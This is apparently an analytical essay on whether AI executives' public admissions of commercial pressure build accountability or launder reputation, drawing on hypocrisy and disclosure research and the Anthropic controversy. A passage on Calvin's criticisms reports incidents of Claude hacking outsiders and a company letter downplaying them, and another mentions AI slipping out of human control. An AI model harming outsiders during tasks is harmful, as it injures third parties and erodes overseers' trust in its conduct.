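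The comparison doesn't show that admissions backfire. Pan Am was reassuring its passengers, not admitting a weakness, and the bombing would have hurt the airline whatever it had advertised. The polls Gioino cites don't isolate the effect of executives' warnings either. In one, by Quinnipiac, more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes. Amodei blames the distrust on the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it has promised.

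Even if Gioino is right about the company's image, the admission could still help accountability, because a public that is more suspicious of an AI company might scrutinize it more. When airlines left safety out of their advertisements, regulators and crash investigators were still responsible for examining it. An AI company that followed the airlines' example might become more popular while outsiders learned less about it.

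### Telling inoculation from an honest warning

An admission has inoculated the public if a later, specific criticism gets less coverage, belief or action than it would have without the admission. This doesn't depend on the founder's motives, because even a sincere admission can weaken later criticism by accident.

Claeys and colleagues came close to measuring this, since they recorded how much attention people paid to later publicity and how it affected the organisation's reputation. But the organisations in their studies had disclosed a particular crisis. An AI founder who admits to commercial pressure has disclosed much less, so a later report of a shortened safety test may not seem like old news. None of the experiments above tested an admission by an AI company, so they don't show whether a general admission would weaken a specific criticism.

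Some accusations are false, so it is not always bad if an admission makes people less likely to believe accusations. A good experiment would therefore include both strong and weak ones. Researchers could show some participants a founder's admission and, a week later, give everyone either a well-documented report of a lapse or a poorly sourced one. Suppose that without the admission, 70% believe the documented report and 40% believe the other. If the admission works as an honest warning, belief in the documented report might rise to 80% while belief in the other stays at 40%. If the admission works as inoculation, the figures might fall to 55% and 25%, which would protect the company against true and false accusations alike.

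Researchers could test whether the admission leads people to act by inviting participants to sign a real petition for stronger oversight. To study its effect on news coverage, they could show the admission to half of a group of working editors, then ask the whole group to choose among several story ideas.

Evidence from real coverage would be harder to interpret. Researchers could count the articles that follow incidents at companies whose leaders have and haven't made admissions, but there are few such companies and their incidents differ. An admission might also encourage journalists to uncover more lapses, which could increase total coverage while reducing the coverage of each lapse. Counting official inquiries as well as articles would help, because a regulator may act on a report that most readers ignored.

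## What candour does for a company's reputation

Experiments on stealing thunder measure how people react to a single piece of bad news. Candour may also affect how they judge a company that keeps doing what it has warned against, because a company that has admitted its faults is harder to call a hypocrite. Psychologists have studied this in individuals.

### Hypocrites who own up

Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that people resent hypocrites mainly for sending a false signal. Someone who condemns cheating seems never to cheat, and gains a better reputation as a result. The researchers tested the idea in five studies in which participants read short stories and rated the characters.

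In the first study, 619 people read about misconduct such as a student cheating in a take-home exam. They thought better of a character who condemned it, but only if they didn't know how that character behaved. In the second, condemning the misconduct improved a character's reputation more than denying it outright. In the third, the characters went on to commit the misconduct, such as downloading music illegally. On a sliding scale that combined ratings such as honesty and likeability, characters who had said nothing beforehand averaged 44.8, those who had falsely denied doing it 36.2, and those who had condemned it 32.1. The hypocrites scored slightly lower than the liars and clearly lower than those who had said nothing.

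The fourth study introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemned the misconduct but admitted that they sometimes did it too. Participants judged them no more harshly than characters who did the same thing without criticising anyone. Jillian Jordan, who led the research, called the extent of this forgiveness "striking", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. In the final study, participants did not extend this forgiveness to characters who admitted to a different but equally serious fault. So the admission seems to help only by correcting the false impression that the speaker avoids the misconduct they condemn.

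Suppose an AI company condemns reckless competition, competes recklessly, and gets caught. If it admitted beforehand that it was doing this, it gave nobody a false impression, and Jordan's theory predicts that people will not punish it for hypocrisy. It could therefore keep acting on its bad incentives with less risk to its reputation. But people would still object to the recklessness. If the third study is any guide, the admission would raise the company's rating from about 32 to about 45, level with a competitor that behaved just as badly and never discussed it.

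Olah's admission may not qualify even for that, because he acknowledged only an influence, while the honest hypocrites confessed to the very act they had condemned. A reader who later learned that Anthropic had cut short a safety test might feel that Olah had owned up in advance. Another might feel that his general remarks were a way of avoiding the subject, which would make the case more like the final study. Jordan and colleagues tested only confessions that matched the misconduct exactly or not at all, and most corporate admissions fall somewhere between.

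A rival theory suggests that owning up gives less protection. *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy*, by O'Connor, Effron and Lucas, considers the possibility that people see hypocrisy whenever someone enjoys moral benefits they don't deserve. Its example is a person who has deceived nobody but feels better about themselves than they should after giving to charity in private. By the same reasoning, a company could be entirely truthful about its incentives and still look hypocritical if it received more admiration for its honesty than its conduct deserved.

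### Admissions that cost more than hypocrisy

Some admissions damage a reputation more than hypocrisy would. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 participants, comparing people who said it is never okay to lie with people who said it is sometimes okay, after both had told equivalent lies. Participants often judged the flexible speakers more harshly, even though those speakers had acted consistently with their stated view and most participants privately agreed with it. In the first five studies, the difference in moral ratings ranged from 0.34 to 0.71 standard deviations. At that size, if one rating of each type of speaker were picked at random, the flexible speaker's would be lower about 59% to 69% of the time.

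Participants took the absolute statement as a sign that the speaker would be more honest in future, even after catching the speaker in a lie. The researchers separately surveyed American government officials, who also expected a flexible stance to hurt the speaker.

The two sets of findings are compatible. An honest hypocrite says that the act is wrong and admits to falling short, while Huppert's flexible speakers said that the act can be acceptable. Olah belongs with the honest hypocrites, since he described the incentives as conflicting with doing the right thing. Anthropic's official position is more flexible. In February 2026 the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. It dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei has defended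 the change as necessary for flexibility (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). If AI companies are like the speakers in these studies, Anthropic might have kept more public trust by leaving the promise in place and breaking it. That would be a bad lesson for companies, because outsiders can at least argue with a weak policy that is accurate.

Retreating from a position does more damage to a reputation if the position was defended in moral language. *Which of the following two people is more of a hypocrite?*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes research by Tamar Kreps and colleagues on leaders who change their minds. People considered them more hypocritical, and supported them less, if they had originally defended their position on moral rather than practical grounds. Similarly, Choi (2022), in *Feeling One Thing and Doing Another*, found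 that people who repeated a misdeed seemed more hypocritical if they had expressed guilt over it than if they had expressed shame, apparently because guilt sounds more like a promise to change. An insider who only describes a pressure makes no such promise, which may be part of the appeal.

### Goodwill as insurance

Management researchers have looked for similar effects in companies. Paul Godfrey argued in 2005 that a company's good works can act as insurance for its shareholders. When a company with a record of doing good causes harm, people are more willing to believe it made an honest mistake, so they punish it less. Godfrey thought this would work only if people believed the good works were genuine.

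Godfrey, Craig Merrill and Jared Hansen tested the idea in 2009, using 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. They compared each company's share price after the bad news with the price expected from general market movements. Companies that had done good works for society at large lost less value than others. Good works for trading partners, such as customers and suppliers, gave no such protection. A speech at the Vatican about the public interest is more like the first kind, though it costs much less than a charitable programme.

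Even slight protection would be worth a great deal to a company as large as Anthropic. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), it went public in November 2026 and was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, before slipping closer to $1 trillion. If a scandal would normally reduce a $1 trillion company's value by 3%, and goodwill reduced the loss to 2%, the goodwill would save shareholders $10 billion.

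However, the 2009 study provides little evidence about whether goodwill protects a company from regulators. It covered only companies that had already faced an official action, so it did not count the actions that officials decided not to bring. It measured how investors reacted, and they may have expected loyal customers to stay without judging the company more kindly themselves.

A company can also gain goodwill by being open about less important things. Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou studied this selective disclosure in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), using data on 4,750 public companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. For each company, they compared the share of environmental impacts it reported with the share of its total environmental damage that those impacts caused. A company that reports eight of its ten impacts looks open, but if those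 eight cause only 20% of the damage, it has concealed the sources of the other 80%.

The companies that did the most environmental damage were less likely to disclose selectively, particularly in countries where they faced more scrutiny and were more exposed to global norms. Scrutiny was not randomly assigned, but the pattern suggests that companies disclose more evenly when outsiders can notice what they leave out.

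AI companies publish a lot about their models but very little about their decisions, and outsiders can check only part of what they publish about the models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Simula's study of one of the long technical reports that Anthropic issues with new models, found that nobody outside the company could reproduce several of the strongest results, because they depended on internal testing tools, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. The analysts found similar practices across the industry, and credited Anthropic with giving more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare and whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

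Nobody can yet calculate for an AI company the gap that Marquis, Toffel and Zhou measured. They had estimates of the damage each company did, including damage it had not reported. The equivalent for an AI company would be an independent record of its safety decisions, including those it would prefer not to discuss. Without such a record, a company that discloses 90% of what matters can look much like one that discloses 10%.

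### The charge of laundering

Critics of Anthropic accuse it of reputation laundering, which means gaining moral standing by appearing candid or associating with respected institutions without changing its conduct to match. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a longstanding critic of large AI companies, used the term "Vatican-washing" in the Guardian on 30 May 2026, five days after Olah's speech. The term echoes "greenwashing", in which a polluter advertises its concern for nature, and implies that Anthropic borrowed the Church's moral authority and gave nothing up in exchange. The analogy is imperfect because greenwashing draws attention away from the pollution, whereas Olah drew attention to the pressures. But he announced no change in Anthropic's conduct, so that part of the charge is hard to dispute.

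Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, made a broader complaint after the February policy change. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used in its marketing. She also thought the company's safety policies had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots can do now, for instance through ordinary errors. On that view, even a sincere admission could mislead people about which dangers to worry about.

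The charge attracted its widest support on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories begin with Anthropic's own warnings that AI able to improve itself might slip out of people's control and leave too much power in a few hands, and object that the company nevertheless "races to build it first". They accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

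The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center called the signatories "a rare coalition", and they are an odd mixture. They include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and three mathematicians who won the Fields Medal. Holly Elmore, who runs a campaign to pause AI development, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. The novelist Joanne Harris and a former prime minister of Nepal also signed.

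According to Constantin's summary, the organisers also said that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Outsiders can check each claim against documents, so the statement is more specific than the admissions the organisers attack.

Nate Soares, who signed the statement as president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more detailed argument the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He wrote that leaders of AI companies regularly acknowledge a sizeable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity. They justify building them anyway by saying that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than others would. Soares was unsure whether that choice is ever moral. But he was confident that anyone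 who makes it takes on an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances, and he thought Anthropic was failing to do so.

Soares illustrated this with a television interview from September, in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic over safety, and came closest to answering when he said that the "chance that things go wrong" is "not all that high". If that account is fair, Amodei was less candid in answering a journalist's question than in his own essay. Soares takes the danger seriously and thinks the company should talk about it more plainly and act accordingly, which is almost the reverse of suspecting that Anthropic exaggerates the danger for publicity.

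### The defence

Anthropic's defenders can point out that many of its people held these views before there was any money in them. Nolan reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some former employees also mentioned personal conflicts between Amodei and Altman. Anthropic had a safety team before a product, and most of its early staff came from the AI safety community.

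Joe Carlsmith is a more recent example. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he described joining the charitable funder Open Philanthropy in early 2019 to investigate ideas summed up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". He joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. His years of work on the dangers of AI at a charity are good evidence that he did not invent the concern to sell a chatbot. They are weaker evidence about the decisions such people make once they have shares and colleagues to consider, which is the problem Olah described.

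Amodei has answered the charge that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its words. In October the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published nine criticisms of the company, which Mowshowitz reproduced with Amodei's reply. Amodei listed things Anthropic had done for safety in the past year at a cost to its business. He said it had supported SB 53, California's law on AI transparency, when doing so was "politically perilous to the company", and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He said it had also put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to companies based in China, supported export controls, clashed with the US Department of War and contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of the whole company, the gift would be worth about $50 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion.

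Amodei acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each item. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, agreed that the sacrifices were substantial and did not think the decisions were schemes. But he thought that other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, had forced Anthropic to make several of them. If so, those decisions reveal little about the company's values.

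After the November statement, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to create "a race to the top on safety", in which it would show that careful development can succeed commercially and other companies would compete to be safe. The spokesperson defended the strategy but didn't address the particular charges about pledges and lobbying, although Amodei had discussed both with Calvin a month earlier. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, calls the strategy deeply flawed but allows that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

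Defenders also argue that silence would be worse. A company that never mentioned its incentives would still have them, and the public would know less about them. Jordan and Sommers (2022), in *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?*, observe that society suffers when people stay silent on moral issues, but that speaking up can make an imperfect person look hypocritical. If critics treat every admission as laundering, a cautious executive may decide to make none. This is a persuasive argument against complete silence, but it doesn't explain why a company that has already spoken about its incentives in general should stop before naming a decision they affected.

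### Does the charge hold up?

The MisAnthropic signatories judge Anthropic by its own warnings, which is how people who disagree about AI could sign the same text. Someone who thinks the danger is real can object that Anthropic is creating it, while someone who thinks it is imaginary can object that Anthropic is exploiting people's fear of it. Candour therefore made the company easier to accuse of hypocrisy, whereas a rival that had never warned about self-improving AI could build it without contradicting itself.

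But warning about a technology while building it is hypocritical only if the warning implies that the company should stop. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company leads the field and 10% if a careful one does. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it competes and has an even chance of taking the lead, the risk falls to 15%, plus whatever it adds by making everyone hurry. On these figures, competing is justified only if the extra hurry adds less than 5 percentage points. Amodei could believe his warnings and still compete if he thinks the added risk is small.

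Nobody has measured the added risk, and the people at Anthropic who estimate it would lose a fortune if they found it was too high. So the strategy may be right, but it depends on an estimate made by people with a conflict of interest. This is a better objection than hypocrisy, and Olah's speech supports it.

The critics' motives deserve some suspicion too. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* hypothesizes that people often accuse a speaker of hypocrisy to reject an unwelcome message. That might apply to a signatory who wants AI to advance as fast as possible and dislikes hearing that it is dangerous. It can't explain why Soares signed, since he thinks the danger is greater than Anthropic admits. Some signatories also have business interests at stake. Igor Babuschkin, for example, runs one AI company and co-founded another, xAI, which competes with Anthropic. These motives don't make the charges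 about the safety policy or the lobbying less true.

It may still explain why the coalition singled out Anthropic even though the coalition itself says Anthropic's rivals are racing too. People can judge someone who does good out of self-interest more harshly than someone who is only self-interested. In *The tainted altruism effect*, Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier experiment on this with 501 Americans. Some read about a shop owner who gave several million dollars to a children's hospital because the publicity would bring in customers. Others read that he spent the money on advertising to bring in customers. On a nine-point scale of approval, the donor averaged 5.28 and the advertiser 6.76, although only the donor had helped any children. Participants also thought the donor was more deceptive.

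The result reversed when the story ended with a reminder of what else the owner could have done with the money. Participants gave the donor 6.56 when told that he could have bought advertising, in which case none of the money would have gone to charity. They gave the advertiser 5.58 when told that he could have given the money to charity. Much of the argument about Anthropic depends on the same choice of comparison. Its defenders compare it with a less careful company that might otherwise lead, and its critics compare it with what it says it believes. A regulator can avoid both comparisons by checking whether the company meets a written requirement that applies to all its competitors.

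### Telling sincerity from laundering

An insincere company might make a public sacrifice if the publicity were valuable enough, so a sacrifice it meant to keep private would be better evidence of sincerity. If records showed that Anthropic had repeatedly delayed models, without announcing it, over safety problems that nobody outside the company knew about, the delays would be hard to explain as marketing.

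Internal documents could also help. Messages from before a speech might show executives discussing its effect on a share offering, or an employee arguing for it against the communications department's advice. It would also help to know whether anything inside the company changed afterwards, such as who can stop a release or how the people who approve one are paid. Outsiders can get very little of this unless the company volunteers it or a court or regulator demands it.

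A company's response to a specific accusation is also evidence. Calvin's list included a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, a letter it later walked back. It also included a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law, and the comment that "you can't do safety from second place". According to Mowshowitz, Amodei agreed the company could have handled these three matters better and took responsibility for them. He dismissed four other items as ordinary business and defended the remaining two, which concerned the safety policies.

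That exchange produced more specific admissions than any of the speeches and essays of 2026, because an outsider chose the questions. It also came closer to accountability in Bovens's sense, although Calvin could not demand documents or impose a penalty, and Amodei did not have to reply. He conceded faults in communications and lobbying, but nothing about whether commercial pressure had affected a safety decision.

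It may not be possible to classify the company as either sincere or calculating. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, told reporters that the coalition saw danger in "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". A company that has convinced itself of this is sincere, but its reputation can still be better than its conduct warrants, and the public will then be misled as much as if somebody had planned it.

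For most purposes, therefore, a forum doesn't need to settle whether the company is sincere. An inspector checking whether Anthropic shortened a safety test needs the test schedule, however honest the company is. Motives become relevant later, when a court sets a penalty for deliberate wrongdoing or a regulator decides how much to leave to the company's discretion. A reputation for candour could also help the company most in those decisions, since Godfrey's insurance works by persuading people that any harm was an honest mistake.

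## Compulsory disclosure in medicine, finance and corporate reporting

Insiders who volunteer an admission choose what to say, and their competitors can stay silent. A government can change both by requiring every company in an industry to publish the same facts, in the same form, at regular intervals. The advisers in laboratory experiments who gave worse advice after disclosing a conflict of interest also had to disclose it, but each client could do little except accept or reject the advice. Published figures also reach investors, regulators, journalists and competitors, who may understand them better than a client and have more power to respond.

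### From a published figure to changed conduct

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) examined eight American disclosure systems and described what must happen for one to work. A rule makes an organisation publish new information. The people who use the information notice it, work out what it means for them, and act differently. The organisation then notices the change in their behaviour, works out the reason, and changes its own conduct. Even five such steps, each with an independent 80% chance of succeeding, would all succeed only about a third of the time.

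All the steps seem to have worked for restaurants in Los Angeles County. Since 1997, restaurants there have had to display a grade of A, B or C in the window, based on an inspector's 100-point hygiene checklist. People see the grade as they decide where to eat, and they can easily walk to another restaurant. Early research found that restaurants with high grades gained revenue and those with a C lost it. Hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illnesses.

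Reports of medical errors had much less effect, although the stakes were higher. When Fung and colleagues were writing, several American states required hospitals to disclose serious errors so that patients could choose safer hospitals. But telling an error from bad luck often takes an expert investigation, and few people witness one when it happens. Most patients ignored the hospital report cards and relied on their doctor, friends and family. Many could not have chosen another hospital because of where they lived or what their insurance covered.

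People may respond to a disclosure in ways that don't serve its purpose. The United States introduced compulsory nutrition labels partly to reduce heart disease, but many shoppers wanted to lose weight. Those who used the labels to choose biscuits low in calories but high in saturated fat would have changed what they bought without reducing their risk of heart disease. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) extended the research to eighteen policies and concluded that such policies are often ineffective or counterproductive, because the information is incomplete, hard to understand or irrelevant to its intended users.

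Organisations sometimes change before their disclosures are published. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first compulsory figures on their emissions came out. A register that hardly anybody reads could therefore still work if the people listed in it expect someone to look.

### Payments to doctors

Drug companies pay doctors for research, consulting and lectures, and buy them meals. Since 2013, American law has required makers of drugs and medical devices to report these payments to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency that publishes them in a searchable database called Open Payments. Doctors have 45 days to review and dispute the entries about them before publication. According to CMS's *What is the Open Payments Program?*, the data for 2025 contain 17.07 million records totaling $14.67 billion. CMS does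 not say which of these relationships might be conflicts of interest.

CMS can fine companies for late or inaccurate reports, but it mostly relies on reminders. In the 2025 fiscal year it contacted 1,211 companies about compliance, sent nine formal warnings, completed four audits and imposed no fines, according to its *Annual Report on the Open Payments Program* (2026). Its reminders led companies to correct or update 2,170 records.

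The best evidence on prescribing comes from an earlier Massachusetts law that took effect in 2009. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *Let the Sunshine In*, used insurance claims to compare doctors in Massachusetts with doctors just across the border in Connecticut, New York, New Hampshire and Rhode Island, which had no such law. They subtracted the change in prescribing among the out-of-state doctors from the change among those in Massachusetts, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a new medical guideline.

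INFORMS's *Are Disclosure Laws Having an Impact on the Physician Pattern of Prescribing* (2020) estimated that disclosure reduced prescriptions of branded statins, which lower cholesterol, by 46% to 54%, branded antidepressants by 50% to 56%, and branded antipsychotics by 31% to 32%. Prescriptions of generic versions also fell, by 25% to 33%, even though their makers seldom pay doctors.

A second study of the same law found a much smaller effect. Chao and Larkin (2022), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, followed 5,730 doctors in five states for 48 months and counted their prescriptions for 262 drugs. Branded prescriptions fell in Massachusetts relative to the other states, mainly among doctors who had prescribed them heavily. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*, which describes a slightly smaller sample, put the decline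 at about 4%. The doctors in that sample worked at academic medical centres, and the study covered more kinds of drug, which might explain some of the gap between the two studies. These differences seem very unlikely to explain all of it, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

Chao and Larkin found that prescribing began to change before Massachusetts released any data, so patients and hospital managers cannot have caused the early change by reacting to the figures. They suggest that some doctors turned down payments or prescribed differently to avoid looking biased. If so, disclosure affected these doctors much as it affected the laboratory advisers who refused a conflict when they knew that clients would hear about it.

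However, the law also banned some gifts, and *Here Comes the Sunshine Act* (Mandell, 2010) calls it the "Massachusetts Gift Ban and Reporting Law". The ban could also have changed prescribing before any figures came out, because doctors who no longer received those gifts would have had less reason to favour the company's drugs. Because both studies compare Massachusetts with states that had neither a ban nor a register, they can't fully separate the two explanations.

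It is also unclear whether patients benefited, because insurance claims show that doctors prescribed less but not whether they prescribed more appropriately. Guo and colleagues suspected that doctors had become more careful about prescribing unnecessary drugs. But the University of Michigan's *Doctors write fewer prescriptions after sunshine laws reveal drug company payments* acknowledges that some of the missing prescriptions might have been for people who needed a statin or an antidepressant.

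Disclosure seems to have had less effect on the payments themselves. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, found no significant change on average. Payments may have risen for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed heavily, and popular doctors continued to earn high fees for speaking and consulting. Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, studied meals and travel paid for by four large drug companies. After the federal law, the number of doctors receiving meals fell by nearly 900 a year in the states around Massachusetts, relative to Massachusetts, where payments were already being disclosed. The number receiving travel did not clearly change. Each comparison used only 16 yearly figures, so it could easily have missed a modest change.

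### What patients noticed

In a national survey reported in *Towards Patient-Centered Conflicts of Interest Policy*, 63.5% of American adults said that knowing about industry payments to doctors would be important to them when choosing a doctor. *Most Patients Do Not Know Their Doctors Receive Industry Payments* reports that 65% of the 3,542 people in another survey had seen a doctor in the past year who had received an industry payment.

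Very few patients find out. Researchers asked people about the register just before its first data came out in 2014 and again in 2016. The share who knew the information was public rose from 9.8% to 12.9%, and in 2016 only 3.1% knew whether their own doctor had taken money, according to *Orthopaedic Trauma Surgeons' Financial Relationships With Industry*. The chain that Fung and colleagues describe therefore broke almost at once for patients. Nobody shows them the register when they book an appointment, and a patient who likes a doctor may not want to look for reasons to leave.

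The register may nevertheless have affected patients who never opened it. In *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) followed 1,388 adults with the same main doctor in both years. They compared people in most of the country with people in Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont, where state laws had already made payments public. Participants rated their agreement with five statements about their doctor, for a trust score from 5 to 25.

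Trust in people's own doctors, which had averaged 20.5, fell by 0.56 points relative to the three comparison states (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.79). That is roughly equivalent to just over half of the patients lowering one of their five answers by one step. Trust in the medical profession fell by 0.35 points. The decline was small, and only 144 respondents lived in the comparison states, so an unrelated local change in opinion could have distorted the result.

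People's trust in their own doctor fell whether or not they knew that the doctor had received payments. Kanter and colleagues think critical news coverage of large payments may have alarmed patients in general. Doctors who had taken no money may therefore have lost some trust, because their patients heard about the profession and didn't look up the individual doctor. An ideal register would have lowered trust in doctors who took a lot of money and raised it in those who took none.

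Olah's statement that every frontier lab faces bad incentives carries a similar risk. People who believe it have a reason to trust all the labs less, but no way to tell which lab resists those incentives best. A careful lab would lose as much trust as a careless one, and would gain nothing from being careful.

### Moving the commission somewhere else

Disclosure rules can also encourage people to hide conflicts of interest where the rules do not apply. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) studied this in India, where about 90% of life insurance buyers use an agent. The researchers trained people to pose as customers and record what agents recommended.

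The agents' advice was poor to begin with. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies during a fixed period, while whole life insurance combines cover with savings. Anagol and colleagues calculated that buying term insurance and putting the rest of the money in a savings account could give a customer more than six times the value of a whole life policy. Yet when customers needed cheap cover against an early death, only 5% of agents recommended term insurance alone. Whole life policies earned the agents much higher commissions.

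On 1 July 2010 the Indian regulator began requiring insurance agents to disclose their commission on unit-linked insurance plans (ULIPs), which invest the customer's savings in shares. Agents already had to disclose the total charges on these plans. The new rule added only the agent's share of those charges, so customers learned about the agent's conflict of interest but nothing new about the price.

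When the undercover customers asked about ULIPs before the change, agents recommended one in 80% to 90% of visits. Afterwards, the weekly figure dropped immediately to between 40% and 65%. The average fall was 25 percentage points, or 19 points after adjusting for the type of insurer, the place of the meeting and the person posing as the customer.

Customers got no better advice as a result. The agents mostly switched to whole life policies, which also paid high commissions but had no disclosure requirement, and they recommended term insurance no more often than before. A regulator who looked only at ULIPs would have seen recommendations fall sharply and might have thought the rule had succeeded.

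The researchers could not randomly choose when the law changed, and more of the later visits were to agents of the state-owned Life Insurance Corporation. Analysed separately, government-owned insurers showed a clear fall, but private insurers did not. But the drop came suddenly in the first weeks of July, so a gradual shift in the market is unlikely to explain it. Olano (2016) reported in *India's insurance agents to disclose commissions to clients* that the regulator extended commission disclosure to traditional life policies in June 2016. According to Outlook Money, the regulator has since discussed replacing large first-year commissions with payments spread over the life of a policy, which would change the incentive itself.

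Anagol and colleagues also describe research on how buyers respond to disclosed costs. Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse found that people took out fewer payday loans after seeing how the fees would add up over time. James Choi and colleagues gave Harvard staff and business students a clear summary of the fees on several index funds, but the participants' choices improved only slightly. In a third experiment, on insurance with large stakes, disclosure did not change what buyers did. The payday borrowers may have responded more because they saw a total they would otherwise have had to work out themselves.

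### Mine safety in the company accounts

American mining companies are the clearest case of disclosure changing conduct. Federal inspectors cite mines for breaking safety rules, and the public could already look up the results. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, to include these records in their financial reports. Crowell & Moring's *Dodd-Frank Financial Reform Act Imposes New SEC Reporting Requirements* (2010) says they must report, among other things, serious violations and orders to close part of a mine because of imminent danger. Companies must also report some orders separately within four days, according to Ogletree Deakins' *Final Rule*.

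Because the safety records were already public, researchers could estimate the effect of putting them in front of investors. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to file these reports with mines whose owners did not. Inspectors visited both groups. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* describes a version of the paper that covered 151 registered owners. At their mines, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. A summary by Christensen and colleagues gives about 11% for both.

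A company could reduce its reported injuries by persuading workers not to report them, but it has much less control over what an inspector writes down. The fall in citations therefore makes it more likely that the mines really became safer. The researchers also found signs that the mines became less productive, which would happen if managers slowed work to make it safer, but not if they only changed the paperwork. Registered owners may still have differed from the others in ways that mattered after 2010, since nobody assigned companies to the two groups at random.

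Investors did react when a company disclosed an imminent danger order. Its value fell by 0.39% on average, according to *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an earlier version of the study. That would be a $19.5 million loss for a company worth $5 billion. The same order was publicly available in government records, but professional investors who read company filings had not necessarily been checking a mine-safety database.

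### Readers with power

Campaigners and regulators, as well as investors, can make a disclosure matter. A 1975 law, which Congress strengthened in 1989, requires American banks to report their mortgage lending, and the reports now include details such as borrowers' race, sex, income and neighbourhood. Local campaigners used the figures to build cases against particular banks and negotiate with them. Regulators also consulted the figures when deciding whether to let a bank merge with or buy another, and research cited by Fung and colleagues found that banks tended to improve their lending before they applied.

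A home buyer, by contrast, might have found the same tables useful but would probably never have seen them. The mortgage figures, mine-safety reports and restaurant grades all reached someone about to make a decision that mattered to the organisation. They also described one organisation at a time, used the same measure for each, and came out repeatedly, so readers could see whether an organisation was better than its rivals or than it had been the year before.

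Open Payments publishes the same kind of figures, but its main audience is less able to use them. Patients rarely look up payments, check only one doctor when they do, and often have little choice of doctor. If disclosure caused the Massachusetts results, the readers who mattered were probably the doctors themselves and the colleagues whose opinion they cared about.

Even a good measure can mislead people about risk. Factories had to report how many pounds of toxic chemicals they released, and journalists used the totals to name the worst polluters. But a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so the headlines encouraged managers to cut the total weight instead of the risk to people living nearby. Total releases fell, but some companies switched to unlisted chemicals that may have been more toxic, and others only changed how they estimated or defined their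 emissions.

### What Olah's statement lacks

Olah's admission fails at the first step of the chain because it covered every frontier lab and gave no figures. A business could not use it to choose between Claude and a rival model, and if he repeats it next year in the same words, readers won't be able to tell from it whether the pressure has grown.

Anthropic could not learn much from the public's response either. If customers left after the speech, the company would not know whether they objected to its pay, release schedule or investors, or to the Vatican. But a company that published the length of its safety tests and then lost a large customer over them would know what to change.

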